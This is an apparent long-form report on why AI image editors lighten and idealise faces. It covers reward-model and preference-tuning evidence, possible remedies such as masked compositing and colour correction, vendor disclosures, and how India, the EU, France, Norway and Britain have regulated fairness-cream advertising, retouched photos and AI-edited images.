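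The effect on ethnicity was small by comparison. When the prompt said only "a person", about 89% of the people looked white before tuning, judging by the published scores, compared with 87% after tuning with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore. The share had little room to rise. Black and East Asian people appeared in about 3% of the clips before tuning and in none after tuning with either version of HPS. This result is much weaker than the 80% from the noise experiment. It is a useful check on that figure because here the researchers changed the network's weights, as a developer would.

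Cai and colleagues then built two reward models. They trained one on millions of pairs in which the man's picture always won, and the other on the same pairs with the woman's picture winning. Tuning with the first gave about 98% men, and with the second about 65%. So a preference deliberately put into the ratings does reach the finished model. The researchers did not try the same with light and dark skin.

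### Losses in encoding and decoding

An editor's autoencoder loses some detail whenever it compresses and rebuilds a photo, so some changes to a face may occur without any learned preference for how faces should look.

Compression probably contributes to smoothing, because the exact position of a pore is hard to store in a small grid. A network that cannot recover that position minimizes its average error by drawing something in between the possibilities, which looks like smooth skin. Developers add other training goals to keep pictures sharp, but fine texture is still the hardest to preserve.

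Compression is a less convincing cause of lightening. The typical error of FLUX.1 Kontext's autoencoder is 7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, or about three points of L*, but this is the error at each pixel, and errors in opposite directions cancel out across a cheek. To lighten skin, the errors would have to be biased toward lighter values. That might happen if the autoencoder learned from few dark-skinned faces and reconstructed them slightly too pale. Researchers can easily check this with an open-weight model by encoding and decoding a few hundred portraits without editing them and measuring the cheeks before and after. Even a half-point bias would matter to users who edit the same photo many times, because the shift adds up with each round.

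### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies changed how an editor was trained and then measured skin tone. The design that Cai and colleagues used for gender would work with small changes. A team could tune three copies of an open-weight editor: one with ratings that favor the lighter version of each face, one with ratings that favor the darker version, and one with ratings that ignore skin tone. All three would then edit the same photographs with instructions that do not mention looks, and the team would compare the lightness of the cheeks. This would show whether tuning can cause lightening and how strong the preference has to be. To learn whether tuning caused lightening in a product people already use, researchers would need the developer's own reward model or a copy of the editor from before the tuning.

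An easier comparison would use pictures that already exist. The million edits that Nair and colleagues released include some by Qwen-Edit, which was built from a generator that had preference tuning, and some by Bagel-Edit, which comes from a model that Mannering and colleagues list as having none. If only Qwen-Edit lightened skin, that would be weak evidence that preference tuning is the cause, because the two models also differ in their training data and design.

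An ordinary audit could also help to separate the causes. Lightening that appears only with words such as "executive" would suggest learned associations, while lightening that is just as strong when the instruction is to change nothing would fit compression. If aesthetic filtering or preference tuning is the cause, faces should also become younger, slimmer and smoother, even when the instruction concerns only a hat. An editor could well show a mixture of these patterns, since several causes can act at once.

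## Can unrequested changes to a face be prevented?

When an edit concerns only part of a picture, an app can prevent nearly all unrequested changes by keeping the original pixels everywhere else. Prevention is much harder when the editor has to redraw the person, such as in new light or a new pose, and nobody has shown a reliable fix for that. Some partial remedies require action by the user, others by the app's developer or the company that trained the model.

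### Describing the face in the instruction

Users can describe their own face in the instruction and tell the editor to keep it that way. Seo and colleagues tested this on a sample of 500 edits from their audit. They had Gemini 3.0 Flash describe the skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features, such as glasses or birthmarks, in each original portrait. The descriptions avoided racial labels, which might trigger stereotypes. One began "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones". The team put each description before the original instruction and reran the edit with the same photo, editor and settings.

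They report the results by group only for FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had changed people's apparent race the most. The table shows how far its scores fell, on scales of 1 to 5.

| Label of the portrait | Fall in race-change score | Fall in skin-lightening score |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.48 | 0.72 |
| Indian | 1.23 | 0.68 |
| Latino | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.79 | 0.43 |
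| East Asian | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| White | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The reported reductions in race change cannot be simple averages over all the edits. They come to 0.87 across the seven groups, but FLUX.2-dev averaged 1.62 before descriptions were added to the instructions, on a scale that starts at 1, so its score could have fallen by 0.62 at most. Perhaps the team counted only the edits that had gone wrong, but they do not explain the figures. The evidence that descriptions reduce race change is stronger than the evidence for how much they reduce it, since human raters also saw less change in identity when the instruction included a description.

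The skin-tone figures are at least arithmetically possible, as they imply a reduction of about 70% in the lightening that the AI judges had seen in FLUX.2-dev's edits. The near-zero result for white portraits is odd, because the judges had scored 44% of all edits to these portraits as lighter. Either many of those scores were false positives, or a phrase like "fair, reddish skin" does little to prevent lightening, since paler skin is still fair.

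The descriptions also weakened the edits, lowering the instruction-following score by 0.43 points on average. This complicates the result, because an editor that does less of what the user asked will also change the face less, and Seo and colleagues did not separate the two effects. They also did not test a short, general request to keep the face the same, which would have shown whether the detail in the descriptions mattered. Such a request is probably not enough, since four of five commercial editors still visibly changed the upper face when Ilyosbekov told them to keep skin tone identical.

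Naming a skin tone is also an unreliable way to get it. When Lu asked FLUX.1-dev to generate people with "pale skin", it did so in 24.5% of pictures, but in 82.5% when the prompt also mentioned snow or night. Mentioning braided hair tended to make the skin darker. An editor also has a photo to guide it, so it should do better, but a word like "executive" may still shift the skin tone away from the one described.

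Even if descriptions worked perfectly, the people whose faces change most would have to do most of the work. A white user could type "make me look like a chief executive" and lose little, but a Black user would have to know about the problem, describe their skin, nose and lips in words the model responds to, and accept a weaker edit. Seo and colleagues conclude that developers should do this work. An app could write the descriptions for users. The experiment tested something close to this, since an AI model wrote its descriptions.

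Users can also avoid re-editing an already edited picture. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026), which presents a rival system called Phota, shows that with most methods the face becomes less like the original after every round of editing. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns that repeated edits can alter details the user wanted to keep, yet it also recommends making one change at a time and using each result as the next input, which is how such errors build up. Working one change at a time makes mistakes easier to spot, but someone who wants a new shirt and a new background would probably keep more of their face by asking for both at once, using the original photo.

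### Pasting the edit into the original

An app developer can protect part of a picture without relying on the editor to obey. Ilyosbekov tested this method, called a masked composite, on requests for a new jawline or nose. It needs no access to the model and has four steps:

1. The app sends the whole photo to the editor and receives a whole new picture.
2. Software aligns the new picture with the original. It finds landmarks on both faces, then shifts, rotates and resizes the new picture until they line up. Without this step, small movements of the head would produce double outlines.
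3. The software draws a mask, which marks the region that the user wanted to change. Its edge fades out gradually, and Ilyosbekov placed it away from the sideburns and the outline of the face, where a seam would be easy to see.
4. The software blends the two pictures. At each pixel it calculates

$$\text{out} = x(1-w) + e\,w,$$

where $x$ is the original, $e$ is the aligned edit and $w$ is the weight from the mask. In the middle of the region $w$ is 1, so the new picture shows through completely. Outside it $w$ is 0, and the original pixels remain.

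In the upper face, where no change was requested, the median colour difference (Delta E) fell from 3.14 to 0.04, which is far too small to see. Inside the requested region it fell only from 6.6 to 6.1, so most of the edit survived. The method worked with all five commercial editors and typically cost about five cents per picture.

The near-zero figure shows only that the program copied the pixels correctly. It doesn't measure changes to the skin inside the mask. If the editor lightens the jaw while reshaping it, the composite combines the lighter jaw with the person's original forehead. When an editor made a jaw narrower, the old outline sometimes showed faintly beside the new one. The software also handled faces in profile poorly, and in early tests it pasted a translucent "ghost nose" onto a cheek. Ilyosbekov therefore made it skip the composite when the head was turned too far, so those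 users get the editor's picture without this protection.

For an everyday request such as a new background, an app could reverse the mask and paste the original person into the edited scene. This should work well if the light and pose stay the same, but it fails when the whole picture has to change. A face photographed under office lights would look like a cut-out on a beach at sunset, and a new hat should cast a shadow on the forehead. If the user asks to turn the head or look thirty years older, there are no original pixels to keep. Professional headshots, like the one Rona Wang asked for, often involve new light and a new pose, so pasting is least useful for some of the edits people complain about most.

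*SR-Edit* applies a similar idea inside the editor. The model identifies the region the instruction concerns, and the program repeatedly corrects drift in the rest of the picture during generation. Seams should be less of a problem because generation continues after each correction. But the program needs access to the generation process, which outsiders have only with an open-weight model. The protection also depends on which region the model identifies. If it applies "professional" to the whole person, the face is not protected.

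### Correcting the skin colour afterwards

Another option is to let the editor redraw the face and then restore its colour. The app measures the average skin colour in the original and edited pictures and shifts the edited skin by the difference. If the lightness (L*) of a woman's cheeks went from 40 to 48 while the editor removed a flower from her hand, the app would subtract 8 from the L* of the edited skin.

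Lee and colleagues used a version of this to prepare training data for their make-up tool. They found that the editor they used to remove make-up could also lighten the skin, even on the neck, so they kept the original picture outside the face, then matched the colour of the face to skin without make-up in the original.

This correction is sensible if the light hasn't changed, but it can introduce a new error if it has. In the earlier worked example, brighter light alone would have taken the woman's skin from L* 40 to about 43.7, so setting it back to 40 would make her look nearly four points too dark. The error would be much larger if she had asked for candlelight or a sunset, because her skin ought to take on the colour of the light.

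*ACEdit* (2026) gives an example of this kind of mistake, though without a person in it. After a request for a sunset, the editor was asked for new backgrounds, but a method designed to keep colours stable between edits kept the sunset's colours. By the third edit the whole picture had a purple-magenta cast, a bear had turned reddish and a clock face was pink.

An app could instead compare the skin with something else under the same light. Lee and colleagues measured the difference in lightness between the face and the neck, which should change little when a room gets brighter. But this check fails when an editor lightens both, as the editor in their study sometimes did. A grey wall, as in the audit control, would be a better reference if it remains in the edited image.

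Correcting the colour accurately requires some estimate of the light, and Lu notes that existing methods for removing the light's effect don't handle coloured or multiple light sources well. When an edit is meant to change the lighting, it may be safer for an app to flag a suspicious result and run the edit again, or show the user both versions.

### Changing what the model learns

A model's maker can try to remove the tendency to beautify. If the model learns it from preference ratings, one inexpensive remedy is to ask the raters a different question. In the ranking test by Mannering and colleagues, asking about "image fidelity/quality" instead of "aesthetic preference" reduced the influence of attractiveness but did not remove it. The evidence for this reduction is modest (p = 0.028, one-sided test, 47 people).

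ImageReward offers some support for giving raters better instructions. It was the reward model least affected by attractiveness in Mannering and colleagues' tests. Its raters were instructed to focus on fidelity and a match with the prompt, and they described and scored each picture before ranking it. Mannering and colleagues suggest that this made the raters look more carefully. However, ImageReward was also one of the two reward models that turned most non-white doctors white in Abdel Magid and colleagues' noise experiment. Better instructions may therefore reduce a reward model's preference for attractive faces without removing its preference for white ones.

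Developers can also correct a reward model after training it. Mannering and colleagues trained a program to predict how attractive people would find a face, then adjusted each reward score $S$ using the predicted attractiveness $A$:

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1.$$

They chose the two $\beta$ values to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\lVert S - \hat{S} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat{S}).$$

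The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. In the second, $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero when a face's attractiveness gives no information about its score. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In effect, the correction lowers a picture's score for having an attractive face.

They generated 10,000 faces with each of five image generators, used 1,000 from each to set the correction and tested it on the rest. The table gives the correlation between attractiveness and score, averaged over the five generators.

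| Reward model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| HPSv3 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| MPS | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The largest correlation left in any combination was 0.11. For HPSv3 on faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. (The starting values are lower than in the team's earlier test, which changed one feature of a face at a time.)

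Mannering and colleagues corrected the scores but did not tune a generator on them, so it is unknown whether its faces would become less idealised. Tuning might raise the score through something the attractiveness predictor misses. The predictor also reflects the tastes of the people whose ratings trained it. The correction targets attractiveness in general. A developer worried about lightening could replace $A$ with skin lightness, though nobody seems to have tried this. For an image editor, it would make more sense to compare each result with the source photo and lower the score if the skin changed for no reason.

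Makers can also change the before-and-after training examples so that the faces in each pair match. After correcting the colours, Lee and colleagues measured skin lightness and the individual typology angle (ITA) in each pair and discarded pairs in which the skin had changed too much. They set strict limits for darker skin on lightening, darkening, changes in ITA and changes in the difference between face and neck, but for lighter skin they rejected only large changes in lightness. This is a good approach for other developers to copy, because a single loose limit would let through pairs that teach an editor to lighten dark skin.

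Fine-tuning can also make an editor more stable over many edits. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) compares results with and without a training component meant to preserve identity. Without it, the editor still followed instructions, but a chef's appearance began to drift at the first edit and had changed substantially by the tenth. In *ACEdit*, a fine-tuned version of FLUX.2 Klein kept colours better than the original over sequences that included many instructions to "keep the image as is". *ACEdit* also reports that the first paper's method, which includes the identity component, blurred pictures and washed out their colours, which would be a poor result for someone with dark skin. These are selected examples of drift in general, so they do not show whether either method protects dark and light skin equally.

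Balanced training pictures may help too, though the one direct test found a small effect. After Lu fine-tuned the image generator SDXL on pictures covering a wide range of skin tones, the share of its pictures with the requested tone rose from 61% to 65%. Lu tested pictures generated from text, not edits.

### What the makers test and publish

These remedies are of little use to buyers who can't tell whether a company has applied them. OpenAI and Google don't publish much that would help buyers find out.

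OpenAI said that ChatGPT Images 2.5 "is better at preserving the subjects in your reference photos", in a launch statement that Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* also includes a customer's statement that users can edit a picture without losing its visual identity. Both statements may be true on average even if results differ between light and dark skin. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports how often the company's safeguards let through sexual, hateful or violent pictures, with separate figures for nine categories, but it gives no figures on how well the model preserves faces, for any group.

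Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), a document about the model better known as Nano Banana 2, reports ratings for "character editing" based on people's side-by-side comparisons of pictures. The new model scored 1,049 and the original Nano Banana 952. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means people would prefer the new model's picture about 64% of the time. Google admits that the consistency of characters between input and output is "not always perfect".

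It does not break these ratings down by skin tone, although it released the Monk Skin Tone scale. Like votes on public leaderboards, the ratings may reward beautification.

Automated tests can also be lenient about minor changes. In *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (2026), researchers told an AI judge of repeated edits to penalise unnecessary changes, including changes to a person's identity, but to be "reasonably forgiving" of minor ones when the main content was correct. That is fair for a shifted lamp, but the judge would probably also pass a cheek that is slightly too pale.

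Neither company appears to have published an equivalent document for its newer editor, GPT Image 2.6 or Nano Banana 2.1. Both could afford the testing, since Balestri measured skin tone in 3,200 pictures from two commercial generators without the companies' help. Before each release, a maker could edit a few hundred consented portraits, asking for no change in some and a new background in others, and publish the average change in L* for each step of the Monk scale. Seo and colleagues also want companies to keep monitoring after release, which matters because a maker can update a closed service at any time.

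## How have regulators handled fairness-cream advertising and retouched photos?

No legislature has written a law on skin lightening with AI image editors in mind. The closest precedents are rules for advertising. India has argued for more than twenty years over how companies may sell skin-lightening creams, known there as fairness creams, and several countries restrict retouched photos in advertisements. These rules changed what advertisers say and show, but there is much less evidence that they reduced the demand for lighter skin. Few of them would apply to an editor that lightens a customer's face.

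### Fair & Lovely and its plots

Hindustan Lever, Unilever's Indian subsidiary, launched the cream Fair & Lovely in 1975. Its early advertisements used shade cards to show a face getting lighter, according to exchange4media's *Hall of Ads*. For years the advertisements were light-hearted romances in which a dark-skinned girl became fair and won the man she loved. *The many shades of fairness*, published by afaqs!, dates a change in tone to the late 1990s, when the company released an advertisement in which a father wishes he had a son instead of a daughter.

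That advertisement, or a later version of it, became the most notorious. In *Doing Well by Doing Good*, Karnani (2007) describes a father who laments that he has no son to provide for him, because his dark-skinned daughter earns too little. She uses the cream, becomes fairer, gets a better-paid job as an air hostess and makes her father happy. Unilever used similar stories abroad. In Malaysia, a businessman bought a ticket from the same train attendant every day but noticed her only after her skin got lighter. In Egypt, a young woman failed to become a television presenter until she used the cream. An Egyptian package showed one woman's face six times, whiter and, as Karnani points out, happier each time.

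The company's website called the cream "the miracle worker" and promised to change skin tone by one to three shades. Karnani quotes dermatologists who doubted that it could do this, because it contained no bleaching agents such as hydroquinone or mercury. Unilever never had to prove that the cream worked, because it was classed as a cosmetic, not a medicine.

### The complaint of 2002

The All India Democratic Women's Association (AIDWA), a large women's organisation, first complained to Hindustan Lever in March and April 2002. Women's eNews' *Indian Women Criticize ‘Fair and Lovely’ Ideal* (2003) reports that the company did not respond. AIDWA then went to the National Human Rights Commission, which passed the complaint to the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting. The ministry sent the company notices. In early 2003 the air hostess advertisement and one other went off the air.

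Sources disagree about who took the Hindustan Lever advertisements off the air. Karnani says the government banned them, and quotes the minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, as saying he would not allow such "repellent advertisements". Women's eNews says the company discontinued them after receiving the notices. Dhillon, in *Feminists halt 'racist' skin-lightener advert*, credits the protests of women's groups. These accounts differ less than they seem to, since a company that gets a notice from the ministry in charge of television has little real choice. Brinda Karat, AIDWA's general secretary, thought the company had acted because of the notices, not because of any "sudden awakening".

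R. Balakrishnan, who made the air hostess advertisement, defended it as an attack on parents who prefer sons. He said the story had to begin with the prejudice to reach a positive ending. But the daughter in the story never challenges the prejudice and instead satisfies it by lightening her skin.

Karnani considers the victory hollow. The government had acted against two advertisements, but Fair & Lovely and its rivals kept running others with similar messages. In July 2004 AIDWA wrote to the head of India's public broadcaster about an advertisement for a competing product, in which a grandmother is delighted that her granddaughter has become so fair. Nobody in the advertisement suffers for being dark, but in the letter, *Portrayal of Women in Advertisements* (2004), AIDWA asked why an advertiser should glorify the girl's fairness at all. This complaint was harder to turn into a rule than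 the one about the air hostess, and nobody has done so since.

### Who could enforce anything?

India's advertising industry regulates itself through the Advertising Standards Council of India (ASCI), which advertisers and agencies founded in 1985. Its complaints panel had repeatedly upheld objections to Fair & Lovely ads, to little effect, and Karnani gives three reasons. ASCI acted only after a complaint, so a campaign could finish before the verdict. Fewer than 100 of the 250 biggest advertisers belonged to it, and some members reportedly left after rulings against them. It also had a staff of five, compared with 150 at its British counterpart.

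ASCI's code later had legal force on television, because the binding advertising code for cable and satellite channels incorporates it, according to the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Indecent Advertisements* (2012), a written answer to a member of parliament. The channels' code also forbids advertisements that project a derogatory image of women. The member had also asked whether advertisements promoted "racist stereotypes equating fairness with beauty". The minister replied that such advertisements "do tend to mislead many people", but did not address the stereotypes.

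### "Dark is Beautiful" and the rules of 2014

In 2009 Women of Worth, a Chennai organisation led by Kavitha Emmanuel, started the "Dark is Beautiful" campaign. It became widely known in 2013, when the actor Nandita Das joined and supporters petitioned Emami to withdraw an advertisement for Fair and Handsome, a cream for men. The advertisement featured the film star Shah Rukh Khan and linked the cream with success.

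ASCI drafted special rules for fairness products the following year. How much the campaign contributed is hard to tell, because ASCI refers only to "strong concern in certain sections of society" that the advertisements presented dark skin as inferior. ASCI's *Code Book* (2023) contains the final version, dated August 14, 2014. It has four rules:

1. Advertisements should not reinforce negative stereotypes about skin colour. They should not show people with darker skin as unattractive, unhappy, depressed or concerned, or as worse off in love, marriage, jobs or promotions.
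2. In the "before" picture, the model's expression should not be negative in the same ways, whether the picture is real or graphical.
3. Advertisements should not associate darker or lighter skin with any class, caste, community, religion, profession or ethnicity.
4. Advertisements should not use skin colour to perpetuate discrimination by gender.

The air hostess advertisement would clearly break the first rule. The second rule, the only one about pictures, concerns the model's expression. It bars advertisers from making the "before" face sad, but none of the four rules stops them from making it darker.

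The draft went further than the final text. The Hindu's *ASCI to rein in ads featuring skin lightening products* quotes a sentence from it: "Advertising should not use post production visual effects on the model/s." Mintel's *New advertising guidelines in India* (2014), published six weeks before the final text, describes this as a ban on effects that exaggerate how well a product works, and wrongly presents it as already in force. ASCI's final text drops the sentence without giving a reason, so India did not adopt a specific rule against digitally altering skin in these advertisements. Perhaps the council thought its general rule against misleading advertisements already covered the matter, or perhaps advertisers objected.

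The companies took the rules calmly. Business Standard quotes Mohan Goenka, a director of Emami, who welcomed them and added that consumers should be free to choose whether to use a product. Advertisers could accept the rules because ads may still show lighter skin as better, as long as they do not show darker skin as worse. In practice there is little difference between the two, and the delighted grandmother described in AIDWA's letter would probably still be allowed.

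The rules also don't cover where an advertisement appears. Citizen Matters' *Fairness cream ads in kids channels* describes a parent's complaint to ASCI after their son saw advertisements for an "instant" fairness powder during a cartoon.

In June 2022 the council extended part of the first rule to all products in its guidelines on gender stereotypes. No advertisement may suggest that a woman has trouble finding a job or a partner because she has dark skin.

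### A bill that never became law

In 2020 the Indian government considered stricter limits on advertising drugs for skin fairness. Since 1954 the Drugs and Magic Remedies Act has made it a crime to advertise drugs as treatments for listed diseases and conditions. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Draft of the Drugs and Magic Remedies (Objectionable Advertisements) (Amendment) Bill, 2020* (2020) proposed a new list of 78 entries, with "Fairness of the skin" at number 19.

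The draft also widened the definition of an advertisement to include endorsements and online material. The existing law allows up to six months in prison for a first offence and a year for later ones. The draft would have allowed up to two years in prison and a fine of up to 1 million rupees for a first offence, and up to five years and 5 million rupees for later ones.

The list has the heading "Name of the disease, disorder or condition", so read literally the bill would have banned advertisements for cures for fair skin, but its intention was plain enough that a court would probably have followed it. A more serious question is whether the law would have covered ordinary fairness creams, since companies sell them as cosmetics and the Act covers drugs. But the Act's definition of a drug includes articles meant to influence the structure or functions of the body, and a cream that claims to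 reduce the skin's pigment arguably fits. Karnani quotes the president of India's dermatologists' association, who said years earlier that these products were really drugs that companies sold as cosmetics "to avoid legal control".

The bill never became law, so no court has had to decide. Medical Dialogues' *Health Ministry Draft to Curb Misleading Health Ads Remains in Cold Storage* (2025) reports that the ministry told K.V. Babu, a doctor who had requested the file under India's freedom of information law, that officials had added no note to it since November 9, 2022.

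When parliament did amend India's health laws in 2026, it moved toward lighter penalties. IANS's *Jan Vishwas Bill, 2026 decriminalises minor offences in health sector* (2026) lists five of the amended laws, and the 1954 Act is not among them. The reform replaced prosecution with fines for some breaches of the law on cosmetics. The Tribune reported that it also dropped a penalty for using government laboratory reports to advertise a drug or cosmetic.

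### New names for old creams

In June 2020, a few weeks after the killing of George Floyd set off protests against racism in many countries, Unilever announced that it would remove "Fair" from the name of its cream, which became Glow & Lovely. Unilever conceded that the words "fair", "white" and "light" suggested a single ideal of beauty, and promised to show women with different skin tones. It had already removed the before-and-after faces and shade guides from the packaging in 2019.

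Unilever kept selling the cream and said it had never been a bleaching product. It contained no bleach, but the company had once promised that it would lighten skin by one to three shades. Unilever started by changing the name, as FaceApp had done when it renamed its skin-lightening "hot" filter "spark". Johnson & Johnson went further that month and stopped selling two lines of creams that people used to lighten their skin.

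Emami kept the name Fair and Handsome for its cream until January 2025, one month after it lost a case about the product. A customer called Jain had complained that the cream had not made him fair. A consumer court in Delhi ruled for him in 2015, but an appeal sent the case back for a new hearing. In December 2024 the court found against Emami again. LatestLaws reports that the court ordered the company to pay 1.45 million rupees to a consumer welfare fund and 50,000 rupees to Jain.

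Bar and Bench's *Consumer forum orders Emami's Fair & Handsome to withdraw misleading ads* reports that the court found Emami had no evidence for its claim of fair skin in three weeks. Emami had argued that results also depended on other things, such as diet and lifestyle, but the package did not mention them. Leaving out such material information is misleading under India's 2022 guidelines on advertising, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. The court did not rule on colorism. Its decision implies that a company may promise fairer skin if its product delivers it, which would have done little to satisfy AIDWA.

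The ruling may not be the main reason Emami renamed Fair and Handsome as Smart and Handsome, since the company gives a commercial one. In *'Fair and Handsome' Now 'Smart and Handsome'* (Dutt, 2025), Goenka, by then the company's vice-chairman, says research had shown a bigger opportunity in male grooming than in "brightening". Emami put the market open to the old brand at 7.59 billion rupees and the market open to the new one at 178.5 billion. Given that difference, it might have dropped "fair" even if it had won. *A single word change* (Manifest Media, 2025) adds that the company had also been fighting Hindustan Unilever since 2020 over the word "handsome".

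### What changed

The wording of the ads changed most. The two best-known brands no longer have "fair" in their names, and advertisers now prefer "glow" and "brightening". The plots changed too. An ad with a story like the air hostess's would break ASCI's rules today, and no large company seems likely to try one, which is a gain for the girls who would have watched it.

Sales do not appear to have fallen in the years for which figures are available. Women's eNews put the fairness market at $140 million a year in 2003, and Karnani put it at more than $200 million in 2006, growing 10 to 15% a year. Mintel estimated 23.3 billion rupees, or about £233 million, for 2012. These estimates come from different sources that may count different products, and all of them predate the 2014 rules. Rising incomes in India would also have produced some growth whatever the government did. Still, the business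 stayed healthy after the withdrawal of two notorious advertisements.

Hindustan Lever had argued that the protests "bear no relationship" to the cream's popularity. Karnani partly agrees, since he thinks the demand comes from prejudices that Unilever did not create, but he criticizes the advertising for helping to sustain them. Nobody has measured how much it did, so it is impossible to say whether twenty years of milder advertising made Indians care less about skin colour.

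### Banning ingredients

Other governments have regulated the ingredients in fairness creams. In 1990 South Africa banned hydroquinone and other bleaching agents from cosmetics and barred advertisers from claiming that a cosmetic could bleach, lighten or whiten skin. Ivory Coast, Ghana and Rwanda have since banned some or all of these ingredients.

The Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury that governments adopted in 2013, prohibited the manufacture and trade of cosmetics with more than one part per million of mercury after 2020. In 2023 its members agreed to remove this threshold, so from 2025 the prohibition covers any cosmetic with added mercury.

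These measures protect people's health, and inspectors can test a cream for mercury, whereas there is no such test for colorism in an advertisement. But enforcement is weak, and the Zero Mercury Working Group, a coalition of environmental organisations, has repeatedly bought creams containing mercury from online shops since the ban. Banning ingredients also doesn't end demand. Use of skin-lightening products was still common in South Africa in 2011, two decades after the country introduced unusually strict rules.

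This approach doesn't apply directly to AI editors, because they contain no dangerous ingredients. It is still an attractive model because it regulates products by measuring them. Regulators could similarly limit how far an editor may shift skin tone without being asked, but no government has done so.

### Rules on retouched photos

Laws on retouched photos are more relevant to AI beautification than rules on fairness-cream advertising, because they cover pictures of real people that software has changed, but most of them deal with weight.

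| Country | Since | What advertisers must do | Does it cover lighter skin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2013 | Label advertisements in which editing made a model look thinner | No |
| France | 2017 | Label commercial photos in which editing made a model look thinner or heavier | No |
| Norway | 2022 | Label advertisements in which editing changed the shape, size or skin of a body | Probably |
| United Kingdom | No specific law | Withdraw advertisements if the editing exaggerates what the product does | Only if the product is meant to affect the skin |

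France's rule did not cover faces or skin, but a 2023 law on influencers extended the labelling duty to promotional pictures in which editing changed the appearance of the face. It also requires a separate label, "virtual images", on promotional pictures of a face or body made with AI. Norway's law also applies to influencers and treats filters like any other editing.

Britain applies its general rule that advertisements must not mislead. In 2011 its Advertising Standards Authority banned two L'Oréal make-up advertisements, featuring Julia Roberts and Christy Turlington, because the company could not show that the make-up could produce the flawless skin in the pictures. In 2021 the authority upheld complaints about influencers who had used a filter when promoting self-tanning products on Instagram, because the filter could make the tan look better than it was. The authority advised influencers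 not to use filters in beauty advertisements if the effect exaggerates what the product can do.

The tanning cases are the closest thing to a ruling on software that changes skin tone, but the principle is narrow. The authority objected because the companies were selling the colour itself. It probably would not have objected to the same filter in a shoe advertisement.

### Do the labels work?

In 2020 the psychologists Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers pooled the experiments on labels for idealised images and found that the labels did not improve viewers' body image. One explanation is that a label does not make the picture any less attractive, so viewers may still compare themselves with a photo they know is retouched. A label can even draw attention to the model's body.

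In most of this research, young women looked at pictures of thin models, so it provides little evidence about skin colour, and even less about how people react to altered pictures of themselves. Labels may also serve simply to tell viewers the truth. A label that discouraged advertisers from retouching would do some good even if nobody read it. Researchers have studied this effect on advertisers much less than the effect on viewers.

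### Do advertising rules reach an AI editor?

ASCI's rules, the stalled Indian bill and the retouching laws all concern what a seller shows or tells the public. None of them would have applied when an AI editor gave Rona Wang paler skin and blue eyes in her headshot, because the editor's maker was providing her a service, not advertising, and she was free to discard the picture.

Rules on retouched photos can apply once somebody uses an edited picture to sell something. If a Norwegian shop uses an editor to change a model's jacket in an ad and the editor also smooths her skin, the shop would probably have to label the picture, even though it never asked for smoother skin and may not have noticed it. This gives advertisers a reason to check what their tools do, but it places no obligation on the toolmaker.

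ASCI's third rule forbids advertisements for fairness products to associate lighter or darker skin with a class or a profession. The image generators that Maurya and colleagues tested gave richer people lighter skin, and one editor in Seo and colleagues' audit lightened a Black woman's skin when it portrayed her as a chief executive. An Indian cream company that advertised with such portraits side by side could be breaking the rule, but the developers of the models that generated them are not, because they did not publish an advertisement.

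But the makers do advertise their editors, and here the Emami ruling may matter more than the rules about skin colour. OpenAI has promoted its image model as better at preserving the people in a user's photos. If a company made a claim like this and its editor regularly lightened dark skin, a customer could argue that the claim was misleading, or that the company had left out something buyers needed to know. The customer would have to prove only that the product did not do what the advertising promised, not that the company was prejudiced. That would be hard to show with one picture, so a regulator with a proper audit would have a better case than a single user.

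European Union discrimination law might also apply. It forbids discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services, including neutral practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. An editor that keeps white users' faces and changes Black users' faces might break this rule. But colour and ethnic origin are not the same thing, and a court would have to decide how much of a disadvantage a paler portrait is. No court appears to have ruled on such a case about an image editor.

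### Labels for AI-edited pictures

Newer laws do apply to image editors, because they regulate AI-made media whether or not it is used in advertising. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act imposes two relevant duties. Companies that provide image generators must mark the output so that software can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. People or companies that use AI to make a "deep fake" must disclose that they did so. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or manipulated content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

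The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

The marking duty does not apply to systems that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter the user's picture or its meaning. Brightening a photo would surely be exempt. It is less clear whether the duty applies when an editor changes a background and also makes the person's skin two shades lighter. A maker could call the lighter skin a minor side effect, while someone with dark skin might well call it a substantial alteration.

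This argument may not matter much to users. An editor that regenerates the whole picture would probably have to mark its output anyway, and the mark is the same whether or not the face has changed. It shows a website that AI was used on the picture. Wang already knew that because she had asked for it, but she needed to know that the editor had changed her skin colour.

The duty to disclose deep fakes falls on the wrong person here, because it applies to whoever uses the editor. It also exempts personal, non-professional use, so a woman who posts a lightened portrait to her friends would owe no disclosure. If she used the portrait for her business, she might have to label as fake a change she had never wanted.

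India adopted its own labelling rules in February 2026 by amending its regulations for online platforms. The rules cover pictures, sound and video that a computer has created or altered to depict a person or event in a way that looks real. Services that let people make such material must label it prominently and attach data that identifies its origin. The government dropped an earlier draft's requirement that the label fill at least a tenth of the picture.

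The Indian exemption leaves more room for skin lightening than the European one. It covers routine or good-faith editing, including enhancement and colour adjustment, as long as the editing does not materially alter or misrepresent what the original shows. A company could describe skin lightening as both an enhancement and a colour adjustment. Whether the change is material would depend on what the picture is for. If an editor lightened a woman's skin by two shades in a photo and she sent it to a prospective husband's family, like those in the West Bengal study, the family would almost certainly consider the change material.

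## Who should decide how an editor makes people look by default?

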